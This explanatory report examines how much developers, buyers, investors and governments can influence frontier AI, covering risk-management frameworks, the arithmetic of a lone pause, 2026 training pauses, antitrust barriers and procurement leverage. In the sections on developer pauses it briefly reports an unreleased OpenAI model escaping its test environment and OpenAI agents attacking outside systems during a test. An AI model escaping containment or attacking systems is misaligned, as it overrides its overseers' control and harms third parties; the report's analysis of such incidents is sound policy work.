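# How far individual organisations can influence frontier AI development, and what that means for risk management

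## What is the difference between influencing and steering frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, while Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete at or near the frontier. Thousands of other organisations buy, fund, insure or regulate the technology, or live with its effects, and most of them have to plan around development decisions that others make.

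### The organisations around a developer

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing time, much of which is paid for with investors' money. Outside evaluators test the models for dangerous abilities. Business customers pay for access, either directly or through software companies that build a model into their own products. Governments write the rules and are often large customers too.

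None of these groups holds all the powers that matter. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and argue that different groups hold these powers with nothing connecting them. Developers build the systems and make the decisions about them. Evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, but at most laboratories they cannot stop anything. Investors could put a price on risk, though they more often reward speed. Governments can regulate, but only inside their borders. Productivity gains arise in the companies and hospitals that use the systems, and any harm will occur there first.

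This position paper offers no measurements and probably understates the power of governments. A government can use the law to halt a frontier developer on its territory, which no customer or evaluator can do. But its laws do not bind developers elsewhere, so even this power does not give it control over the whole field.

### Steering, influence and exposure

Steering means being able to set the pace or direction of frontier AI development as a whole, whatever others do. Influence means changing the likelihood, terms or timing of something that others decide. Exposure means the ways frontier AI can help or harm an organisation, whether or not the organisation uses it.

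The words "whatever others do" make steering a demanding standard. A developer can decide to delay its own model by six months, but it has steered the field only if the field slows down too, which depends on whether its rivals use the six months to overtake it. Influence requires much less. A customer that persuades a developer to keep an old model running for an extra year has exercised influence, even though the developer made the decision.

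An imaginary regional bank has forty branches, a few thousand business borrowers and a small technology team. It buys a customer-service assistant from a software vendor, which pays a frontier developer for the underlying model.

The bank's exposure is large. The assistant may give a customer wrong advice. Criminals may use cloned voices to talk staff into releasing payments. Some borrowers run call centres or translation agencies and may lose their business to AI before they have repaid their loans. The bank may also benefit by processing loan applications faster and more cheaply.

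An organisation that buys frontier AI has a little influence over its development but cannot steer it. The organisation can ask the vendor for better terms, choose a different vendor, answer its regulator's consultations and work through its trade association.

The bank's exposure to AI is only loosely connected to its influence over AI development. If the bank cancelled every AI contract tomorrow, staff at the developer might never hear of it. The criminals would still have their cloned voices, the call centres would still be losing customers, and rival banks would still be cutting their costs. The bank would have removed the faulty assistant and very little else. A risk register that lists only the AI tools the bank has bought would therefore miss most of its exposure.

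### What an organisation deals with, and what it has to live with

Scenario planners help organisations prepare for several possible futures instead of one forecast, and they need a line between what their client can affect and what it cannot. The line they use goes back to two social scientists, Fred Emery and Eric Trist. Emery and Trist (1965), in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, sorted the connections that matter to an organisation with a simple notation, in which 1 stands for the organisation and 2 for its environment:

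- L11: links between parts of the organisation.
- L12 and L21: exchanges between the organisation and its environment, in either direction. They called these transactional.
- L22: links between parts of the environment, which the organisation is not a party to.

Their contribution was to take L22 seriously. They compared the problem to a javelin throw. Studying the thrower can explain the aim and the release, but the flight also depends on the weather, which follows its own laws.

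Their main case was a British canning company with some 65 percent of the market for one canned vegetable. Relying on that position, it put several million pounds into an automated factory that could only do long production runs. While the factory was being built, the last post-war controls on steel strip and tin ended, so cans became cheap and new small firms began canning imported fruit. These firms wanted winter work for their machines. Quick-freezing had created a surplus of vegetables that were unfit for freezing but fine for canning, and the firms bought these cheaply. Supermarkets, which were then spreading, wanted cheap tins to sell under their own names. Within three years the small canners had over half the market.

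At the start, nobody in that chain was competing with the company. Its managers failed to see that outside events were connecting, and they first responded with a huge effort to defend the old product. The company's dominant market share had given them a lot of influence over customers and suppliers, but none over that chain of events.

Emery and Trist called an environment a "turbulent field" when change comes from the environment itself as well as from competitors' moves. They gave three causes, all of which describe frontier AI fairly well: organisations so large that their actions set off new processes around them, closer ties between business and public regulation, and competition through research and development. They argued that no organisation in such a field, "however large", can adapt through its own direct actions alone. Their second case was the National Farmers Union, which had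 more than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers of England and Wales as members but still could not rely on the old level of price support once the military reasons for it had faded. The work shows that size in one's own market is a poor guide to power over the wider environment, though two British cases and a typology do not establish a law.

The label "contextual environment" came later. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach that scenario planners at Oxford use. It credits the distinction to Emery and Trist, and its fuller development to Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996). In this version, the transactional environment contains the actors an organisation deals with, including suppliers, customers, competitors, partners and other stakeholders. The contextual environment contains the factors beyond the organisation's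 direct influence, such as macroeconomic conditions and technology. Scenario planners then consider how the contextual environment might transform the transactional one.

Rolls-Royce, one of the cases, had half the market for engines on wide-body airliners. In 2014 and 2015 its management issued five profit warnings, and the share price fell by more than half. The causes were mostly unrelated: a dip in aircraft orders, slower growth in China, cheaper oil, and the effects of the Fukushima nuclear accident on its civil nuclear business.

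For most organisations, frontier AI is an outside shock. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the introduction of AI alongside climate change, wars and sudden tariff changes as a source of uncertainty that businesses must address. But what counts as an outside shock varies by organisation.

A frontier developer's own models are an internal matter, since it decides what to train, what safeguards to add and when to release. Its relationships with rivals, chip suppliers and regulators are transactional, meaning that it can influence these groups but not control them. It cannot set the pace of the field as a whole because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow only its own work.

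A large cloud provider deals with developers directly and on an enormous scale. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, The Information, a technology news outlet, estimated that the computing agreements Anthropic alone entered in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. A provider can change the price, start date and conditions of use for one developer. It usually cannot keep that developer from signing with a competitor, and once it has built the data centres, it has its own reasons to want them full. Some cloud providers, such as Google, also train models themselves.

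A large buyer, such as a multinational insurer or a government department, can negotiate the terms of service with its AI developer, so those terms are transactional. The next model's capabilities and release date are contextual, meaning the buyer cannot influence them.

A small firm often has no dealings with a developer. It deals with its software vendor, its insurer and its trade association, and almost all frontier AI work happens outside these organisations. The regional bank is in roughly the same position, except that it also has regular contact with a regulator.

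An organisation can sometimes affect what lies beyond this boundary, though. Merrelyn Emery, who developed these ideas further with Fred Emery, writes in *Fifty Years On* (2026) that an organisation and its environment determine each other. The 1965 paper already allowed for this, since it held that in a turbulent field the consequences of an action need not fade with distance and may grow beyond anything the actor expected. For instance, a small firm's lawsuit over a faulty AI product could produce a ruling that every developer has to follow, but the firm could not have counted on that. An effect that nobody can direct or repeat is a weak basis for a plan, so it makes sense to treat the contextual environment as given and to check from time to time whether the organisation can now influence some part of it.

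### The ordinary risk management cycle

Organisations already have a routine for threats and opportunities of every kind. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the organisation-wide process of identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks to its objectives. One widely used guide comes from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, under the number 31000. ISO, in *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Here is its cycle, with the bank's problem of cloned voices as the example:

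1. Set the scope, context and criteria. The bank decides which objectives are at stake and how much fraud loss it will accept in a year.
2. Identify the risks. An organisation should do this "whether or not their sources are under its control", so cloned-voice fraud goes on the list even though the bank has bought no voice software.
3. Analyse them. Staff estimate how likely the fraud is, how much it could cost and how well the existing checks work.
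4. Evaluate them. Managers compare the result with the criteria and decide whether to act, study the matter further, leave things as they are or reconsider the objective.
5. Treat them. The bank picks its responses, carries them out and judges whether it can accept what remains.

Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping run through all of this, and the cycle repeats as conditions change.

The bank's lack of steering power starts to matter in practice at the treatment step. ISO's options are to avoid the activity, take more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. The bank cannot remove the source, because other people build the technology. It could avoid the risk only by giving up telephone banking. It might lower the likelihood slightly by joining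 other banks in asking developers for stronger safeguards. It can also require staff to call customers back on a known number before releasing a large payment, which it could do this month without anyone else's consent.

The request to developers is a shaping action, one that an organisation takes to change what developers or rule-makers do. The call-back rule is a preparing action because it reduces the bank's own loss, or keeps its options open, whatever developers do. Both fit within ISO's list, which includes no guidance on how a manager should divide a budget between them.

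The other well-known guide comes from COSO, a private-sector body sponsored by American accounting and finance associations. COSO first issued its framework in 2004, and the revision, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), ties risk more closely to strategy and performance. In the University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview*, an organisation ranks its risks by severity in light of its risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take), then selects responses, takes a portfolio view of the total and reports to the people responsible. The portfolio view is particularly useful for frontier AI, which can cause the bank losses through fraud, bad loans and a vendor failure. Three departments may each judge their own share tolerable without anyone adding them up.

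Neither guide guarantees anything. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 but does not offer it as a basis for certification. By March 2026, ISO had closed the comment period on a committee draft of a third edition.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

The analysis step of this cycle is the hardest to apply to frontier AI because it requires some judgement of how likely events are. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify and suggests combining several techniques.

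The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure, from the structure of a game of chance or from a long record of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations that offer no such basis. Mortgage defaults are mostly risk in Knight's sense, because the bank has thousands of past loans to count. It has no such set of past cases for estimating how many of its loans to call centres will fail by 2030 because of AI. Ramírez and colleagues make the same point about turbulent conditions generally, where past facts and their distribution are either irrelevant or missing, so they do not assign probabilities to their scenarios.

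*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, 2003), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a fuller definition. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model connects actions to outcomes, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Including disagreement is an important addition to Knight. Suppose one director of the bank expects AI agents to replace most call centres within three years, while another expects call centres to adopt the same agents and survive with fewer staff. They disagree about how agents will affect call centres, so averaging their two default rates would produce a number neither believes.

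Some decision theorists reject Knight's distinction. Anyone who has to choose, they say, can state the odds at which they would bet, and those odds are a probability. ISO's definition of likelihood also covers such subjective judgements. The objection is fair, and it rules out the conclusion that nothing can be estimated. But personal probabilities do not settle an argument between two directors who hold different ones, and a figure of 20 percent looks the same on a risk register whether it rests on ten thousand loans or on one person's hunch. Directors can use methods that do not require them to agree on the odds before choosing a plan, mostly by looking for one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures.

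A bank that overestimates its influence over developers will put off the call-back rule, and one that underestimates it will never make a request that its vendor might have granted for free. Each organisation, including a leading developer, therefore needs to work out how much it can change the course of frontier AI, and what to do about the part it can neither change nor forecast with confidence.

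## Can a frontier developer steer the field on its own?

If any single organisation could steer frontier AI, it would be a leading developer, because it controls its own training and releases. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of one such developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the industry must slow down and that his company could take only the first step alone.

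Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this had sharply sped up progress since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but he thought an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

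His plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law hinders this. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step, which Anthropic took alone, makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

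Rosenbacke and colleagues reach the same conclusion by distinguishing between building, checking and stopping. They define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or reverse it in time. A developer may have that capacity over its own models but not over a rival's. They argue that a developer stopping alone risks giving up its position among the leaders and leaving the world "no safer".

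### The arithmetic of a pause

"No safer" is a little too strong, because a lone pause can buy some time. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival, both improve at the same speed, and the leader stops work for *P* months. The frontier is set by the most capable model anyone has, so it stands still until the rival draws level, which takes *L* months, or until the leader starts again. Therefore:

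delay to the frontier = the smaller of *P* and *L*

If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for twelve months, its rival catches up after three months and spends the other nine moving ahead. The pause delays the frontier by three months and leaves the developer nine months behind when it resumes. Extending the pause to two years would put the developer another twelve months behind without delaying the frontier any further.

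This assumes that the pause is total, that both companies otherwise improve at a constant speed, and that the rival neither reacts to the leader nor depends on it. The last assumption matters most. If rivals work at a multiple *r* of their normal speed during the pause, the delay becomes *P* minus whatever distance they have gained beyond the leader, which is *rP* − *L* if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here are the results for the same three-month lead and twelve-month pause, with the leader's position measured in months of normal progress:

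| What rivals do during the pause | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop as well | 12 months | 3 months ahead |
| Work at half speed | 9 months | 3 months behind |
| Keep their pace | 3 months | 9 months behind |
| Work a quarter faster | None | 12 months behind |

If the leader pauses, rivals that had been learning from it might slow down without meaning to. They can copy its published methods, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, or see from its releases which ideas work. Once the leader stops, they have to discover more for themselves. But a pause could also send customers and researchers to the rivals and speed them up. Nobody has a good estimate of *r*, and the plausible values range from a year's delay to none.

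Recursive self-improvement also weakens the assumption that progress moves at a constant speed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If research speeds up as models improve, the same number of months represents more and more progress, and a company that stops early may struggle to catch up.

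The model also implies that any one developer can push the frontier forward by building something better, but that holding it still requires everyone near the front to stop. This weakens the hope that a careful leader will slow things down. Amodei accepts part of the argument in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

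### How long the leads last

Leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. A six-month pause would last almost four times as long.

However, the count includes companies displacing their own models, so a company may stay in first place for longer than any one of its models does. Time in first place is also an imperfect measure of a lead because it depends on when companies choose to release their models, and a developer with a strong unreleased model is further ahead than it appears.

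Amodei himself estimates a longer gap. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news commentary, he says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On either estimate, a developer acting alone could delay the frontier by only weeks or a few months unless its rivals also slowed down.

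### What happened when developers held back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, once committed the company unconditionally to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a real weakening, although a developer with no lead does not delay the frontier by pausing alone.

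Anthropic has since made a conditional promise. An article in the legal publication Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. How much this promise matters depends on what the developers want. If each would prefer to slow down provided the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another. But someone also has to enforce the deal if each would prefer to keep going while the others slowed.

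Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leans towards the second view. Caution benefits society as a whole, but the burden falls on the cautious company, so each company has a reason to free-ride on the others. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. AI developers disagree about where their own threshold lies, so they may also fail to cooperate even if they want to.

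Several developers did hold back during 2026, which gives some evidence on how rivals respond:

- **February to June, Anthropic.** The company kept back its Mythos model. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post.
- **August, OpenAI.** After an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that one type of training had stopped for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that type had waited until 28 August.
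- **August, Anthropic.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.
- **September, OpenAI.** Following further security breaches, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved a planned release after internal researchers raised safety concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), named the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.
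- **November, Anthropic.** Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model, the long first stage in which it acquires its basic abilities, would start in January instead of November. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Rivals did not visibly follow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week as OpenAI's suspension, and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. By early December no competitor had publicly matched Anthropic's pretraining delay. OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's, but cited the pause it had already taken in September.

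Release dates are weak evidence about training, because a model that comes out in October may have finished most of its training by August. Google could have slowed its next model without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI's September pause may also have made Anthropic more willing to delay in November. But OpenAI was responding to its own security breaches, while Anthropic described its delay as proactive rather than a response to an incident. Two companies with similar worries might well have slowed down in the same few months without influencing each other.

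In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage. They argued that without shared standards, a company that slows down cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. Outsiders have trouble checking even OpenAI itself. On 1 December it was still unclear whether its suspension was in force, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* from Webtekno.

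Anthropic's delay is hard to audit for the same reason. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October about one of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The length of the delay is less certain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up part of the lost time.

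Anthropic used the pause to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. A pause can therefore make a company's own models safer even when it barely changes the pace of the field. That is a good reason for a developer to pause, though it is separate from steering the field.

Anthropic's other November measure was even smaller. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely capable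 AI. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about one to one and a half years, although other work could fill some of that time.

### What a leader can do alone

The case that a leading developer can steer the field is stronger for safety practices than for pace. A developer sets the terms on which customers use its models, including what it blocks and whom it refuses, and it can withhold a capability altogether. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote in response to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to deploy what they had developed. However, a developer's terms stop binding a customer who moves to a rival, and a company can still use a withheld model in its own research.

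Rosenbacke and colleagues propose another option, in which a developer is the first to publish who inside the company can stop a training run, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A developer could do this immediately, without anyone's agreement. They chose these disclosures partly because competitors would learn about the developer's governance but not its capabilities, so it would lose little by going first. They leave binding limits to a contract between developers and eventually to law, because a rule that obliges only the first company to wait would recreate the race problem.

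Amodei calls the broader mechanism a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in the November essay that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that help with recruitment, but less so for a long pause, which may drive away researchers who want to train the next model. Amodei also gives no count of how often it has worked.

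*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026) raises the more basic objection that to lead on safety in this way, Anthropic also has to race on capabilities, which encourages rivals to do both. If the practices at the "top" are still inadequate, the field has adopted some better practices but reached dangerous systems sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

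A leader can also open negotiations. The September essay quickly drew support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI copied the pledge on embedded evaluators. But the day before the essay came out, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals at a staff meeting. Amodei may have done more to publicise the discussion than to start it.

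By the end of November the two companies had also begun discussing how to measure progress. OpenAI proposed setting capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. OpenAI wants the companies to agree on the thresholds, whereas Amodei wants a law, and neither company can create its preferred arrangement by itself.

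A leading developer has more influence than anyone else in the industry, but not enough to steer the field. It can change what rivals discuss, and sometimes what they adopt when adoption requires little sacrifice. No developer's pause in 2026 demonstrably slowed another developer.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The obvious remedy is for the leading companies to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without having to examine their effects on the market. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

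A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and the firm warns that even a compelling safety justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful. Much would depend on the agreement's wording. Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable face much less legal risk than companies that promise to slow down together, but their agreement doesn't commit them to slowing down. An existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

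Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegations may fail, since similar public statements by several executives do not prove that they made a deal. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the open discussion that coordination requires.

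Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even where it is clearly beneficial. Another Lawfare article proposes a modest remedy that would need no new law. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies share test results, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would probably need an explicit exemption or a government-run process.

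Critics distrust the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. The critics have a point, because a joint pause preserves the leader's lead and takes away months in which a challenger might have overtaken it. A leader could therefore propose the same agreement for commercial gain or for public safety, and outsiders cannot infer its motive from the proposal. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the terms and check compliance, but it does not show that the safety argument is wrong.

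A law that slowed every American developer would avoid the need for a private agreement, and Amodei centred his November essay on legislation. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, and China's *Global Times* newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

Even a successful American law would be limited by competitors in other countries, just as one company's pause is limited by rival companies. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep their pace, a two-year American pause delays the frontier by nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If export controls on chips and the loss of American models to copy halve the Chinese developers' pace, the same pause delays the frontier by 21 months.

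## What can one buyer change through procurement?

A frontier developer cannot slow its rivals by holding back, but it needs customers, and they can set conditions through procurement, the process of choosing a supplier and agreeing terms. A hospital group could ask for more safety testing, and a bank could ask that its data not be used for training. Most such requests have little effect by the time they pass from the buyer's lawyers to the people who train the model.

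### From a clause to a change

An imaginary insurer spends $10 million a year on a frontier model that helps it handle claims. Its staff have spent months testing the model and do not want it to change overnight, so they ask the developer for 180 days' notice before it alters or withdraws the model. For this request to change how the developer treats customers in general, five things have to happen:

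1. The insurer gets the condition into a contract that binds the developer.
2. The developer believes that the insurer will buy elsewhere if it refuses.
3. Complying costs the developer less than it expects to lose by refusing.
4. The insurer can check that the developer has complied.
5. The developer extends the change to other customers.

A clause binds only the companies that sign it. The regional bank's contract is with its software vendor, which cannot make promises on the developer's behalf. Larger buyers often buy through an intermediary too. Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud providers' marketplaces, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, a summary of the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The wording of a clause also matters, because a court can tell whether a developer gave 180 days'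 notice but would struggle to judge whether a model is "safe".

Many buyers never get to negotiate. Amelia Williams, whose employer advises companies on adopting AI, writes in Observer that a few dominant providers can set their terms and change them without consulting clients. She adds that suppliers selling agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, increasingly exclude liability for the main AI-related harms.

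Buyers often can't credibly threaten to leave because switching is hard. The insurer would have to test another model, rewrite its instructions and retrain its staff. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, in which 47 percent said their business would stop working properly if its main AI vendor shut off the service. The poll measures opinion, and Zapier sells automation software, but an executive who believes this is unlikely to switch vendors over a notice period.

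Some companies say that safety is one reason they switch models. In a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), organisations that changed models cited security and safety most often (46 percent), just ahead of price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent). But the main shift in that year's market followed capability, as some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Many respondents may also have taken "security and safety" to mean data protection more than a frontier model's effects on the wider world.

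If the threat is credible, the developer weighs the cost of complying against the expected loss from refusing:

expected loss from refusing = chance that the buyer leaves × what the buyer spends

If the developer sees a 20 percent chance of losing the insurer's $10 million a year, refusing a notice period costs it $2 million a year on average. Keeping an old model available for a few more months might well cost less, so the developer has a reason to agree. But the insurer has no chance of getting the developer to hold back its next model until outside evaluators approve. If the wait reduced the revenue of a developer earning $65 billion a year by just 1 percent, it would cost $650 million, more than 300 times the expected loss from refusing.

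A buyer can easily check whether a developer gave the agreed notice before changing a model, because the buyer will see when the model changes. A promise about training data is much harder to check, because customers cannot inspect a training run. Buyers often ask for an outside auditor's certificate instead, but it can be no more reliable than the standard the auditor applies.

Finally, the developer can grant the concession to one customer without changing anyone else's contract. Suppliers sometimes reserve better terms for customers who pay more. Williams describes how organisations on the cheaper plans of GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, found in early 2026 that their private data was being used to train AI. A developer has more reason to change its standard terms when many customers ask for the same thing, or when maintaining two sets of terms is more trouble than maintaining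 one.

### How concentrated the market is

A buyer's threat to leave also depends on which other suppliers it could use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 88 percent of business use of large language models, according to Menlo Ventures' annual report on generative AI in business (2025). Williams gives the same figure without naming a source.

Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. It led the Series D round and took part in the $3.5 billion Series E, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to Dataconomy. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at well over a trillion dollars, so Menlo has had a lot to gain from people believing that businesses prefer Claude. The report does mark Anthropic's name with an asterisk.

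An earlier Menlo survey, from summer 2025, put Anthropic's market share at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at 20 percent, for a total of 77 percent. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points for Anthropic's share, so the ranking was uncertain.

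The conflict of interest affects the ranking more than the total, because counting some of OpenAI's customers as Anthropic's would not change the three companies' combined share. Three developers probably served most business demand in 2025, but the 88 percent figure is too exact and is now a year old.

Concentration among three suppliers weakens the bargaining position of a buyer that wants a condition none of them offers. It can also help, because a buyer that persuades one supplier may change the terms for a quarter or a third of the market. Three suppliers are enough for competition over a concession that is easy to grant, since any of them could offer the notice period to win the insurer's business from another.

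### The arithmetic of one customer

A developer with annualised revenue of $65 billion is roughly the size of Anthropic, which took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $68 billion a year. The insurer's $10 million is about 0.015 percent of $65 billion. It would take 325 customers of the insurer's size to make up 5 percent of the developer's revenue, or $3.25 billion.

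Anthropic does not have that many, since only about 250 customers spent $10 million or more with it in the year to September 2026, though some spent far more. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5 percent each. One of these customers can therefore threaten to withdraw as much revenue as the whole imaginary coalition, without organising other buyers.

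Rapid growth weakens the threat further. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or $21.6 billion at an annual rate. On average, the company added about $10 million in annual revenue every hour over those three months. Much of this came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even after accounting for those who had left. The largest customers' shares of revenue have also fallen. Two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but none supplied more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

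Share of spending is still a poor measure of influence. It overstates the insurer's power if the developer is short of computing capacity, because the developer can sell the capacity the insurer stops using to someone else. Anthropic warned investors that it might not secure enough computing capacity to serve its customers adequately.

A buyer can also have more influence than its spending suggests. If a well-known hospital publicly drops a developer, many other hospitals may worry. One more request for something the developer's sales staff already hear about every week may tip a close decision. Cloud providers control access to other customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that these providers could give their own competing models better prices or placement. Governments can also resort to the law.

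The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic is a good test of how much one buyer can change through procurement. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year. Judged by revenue alone, the Pentagon had as much influence as ten insurers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

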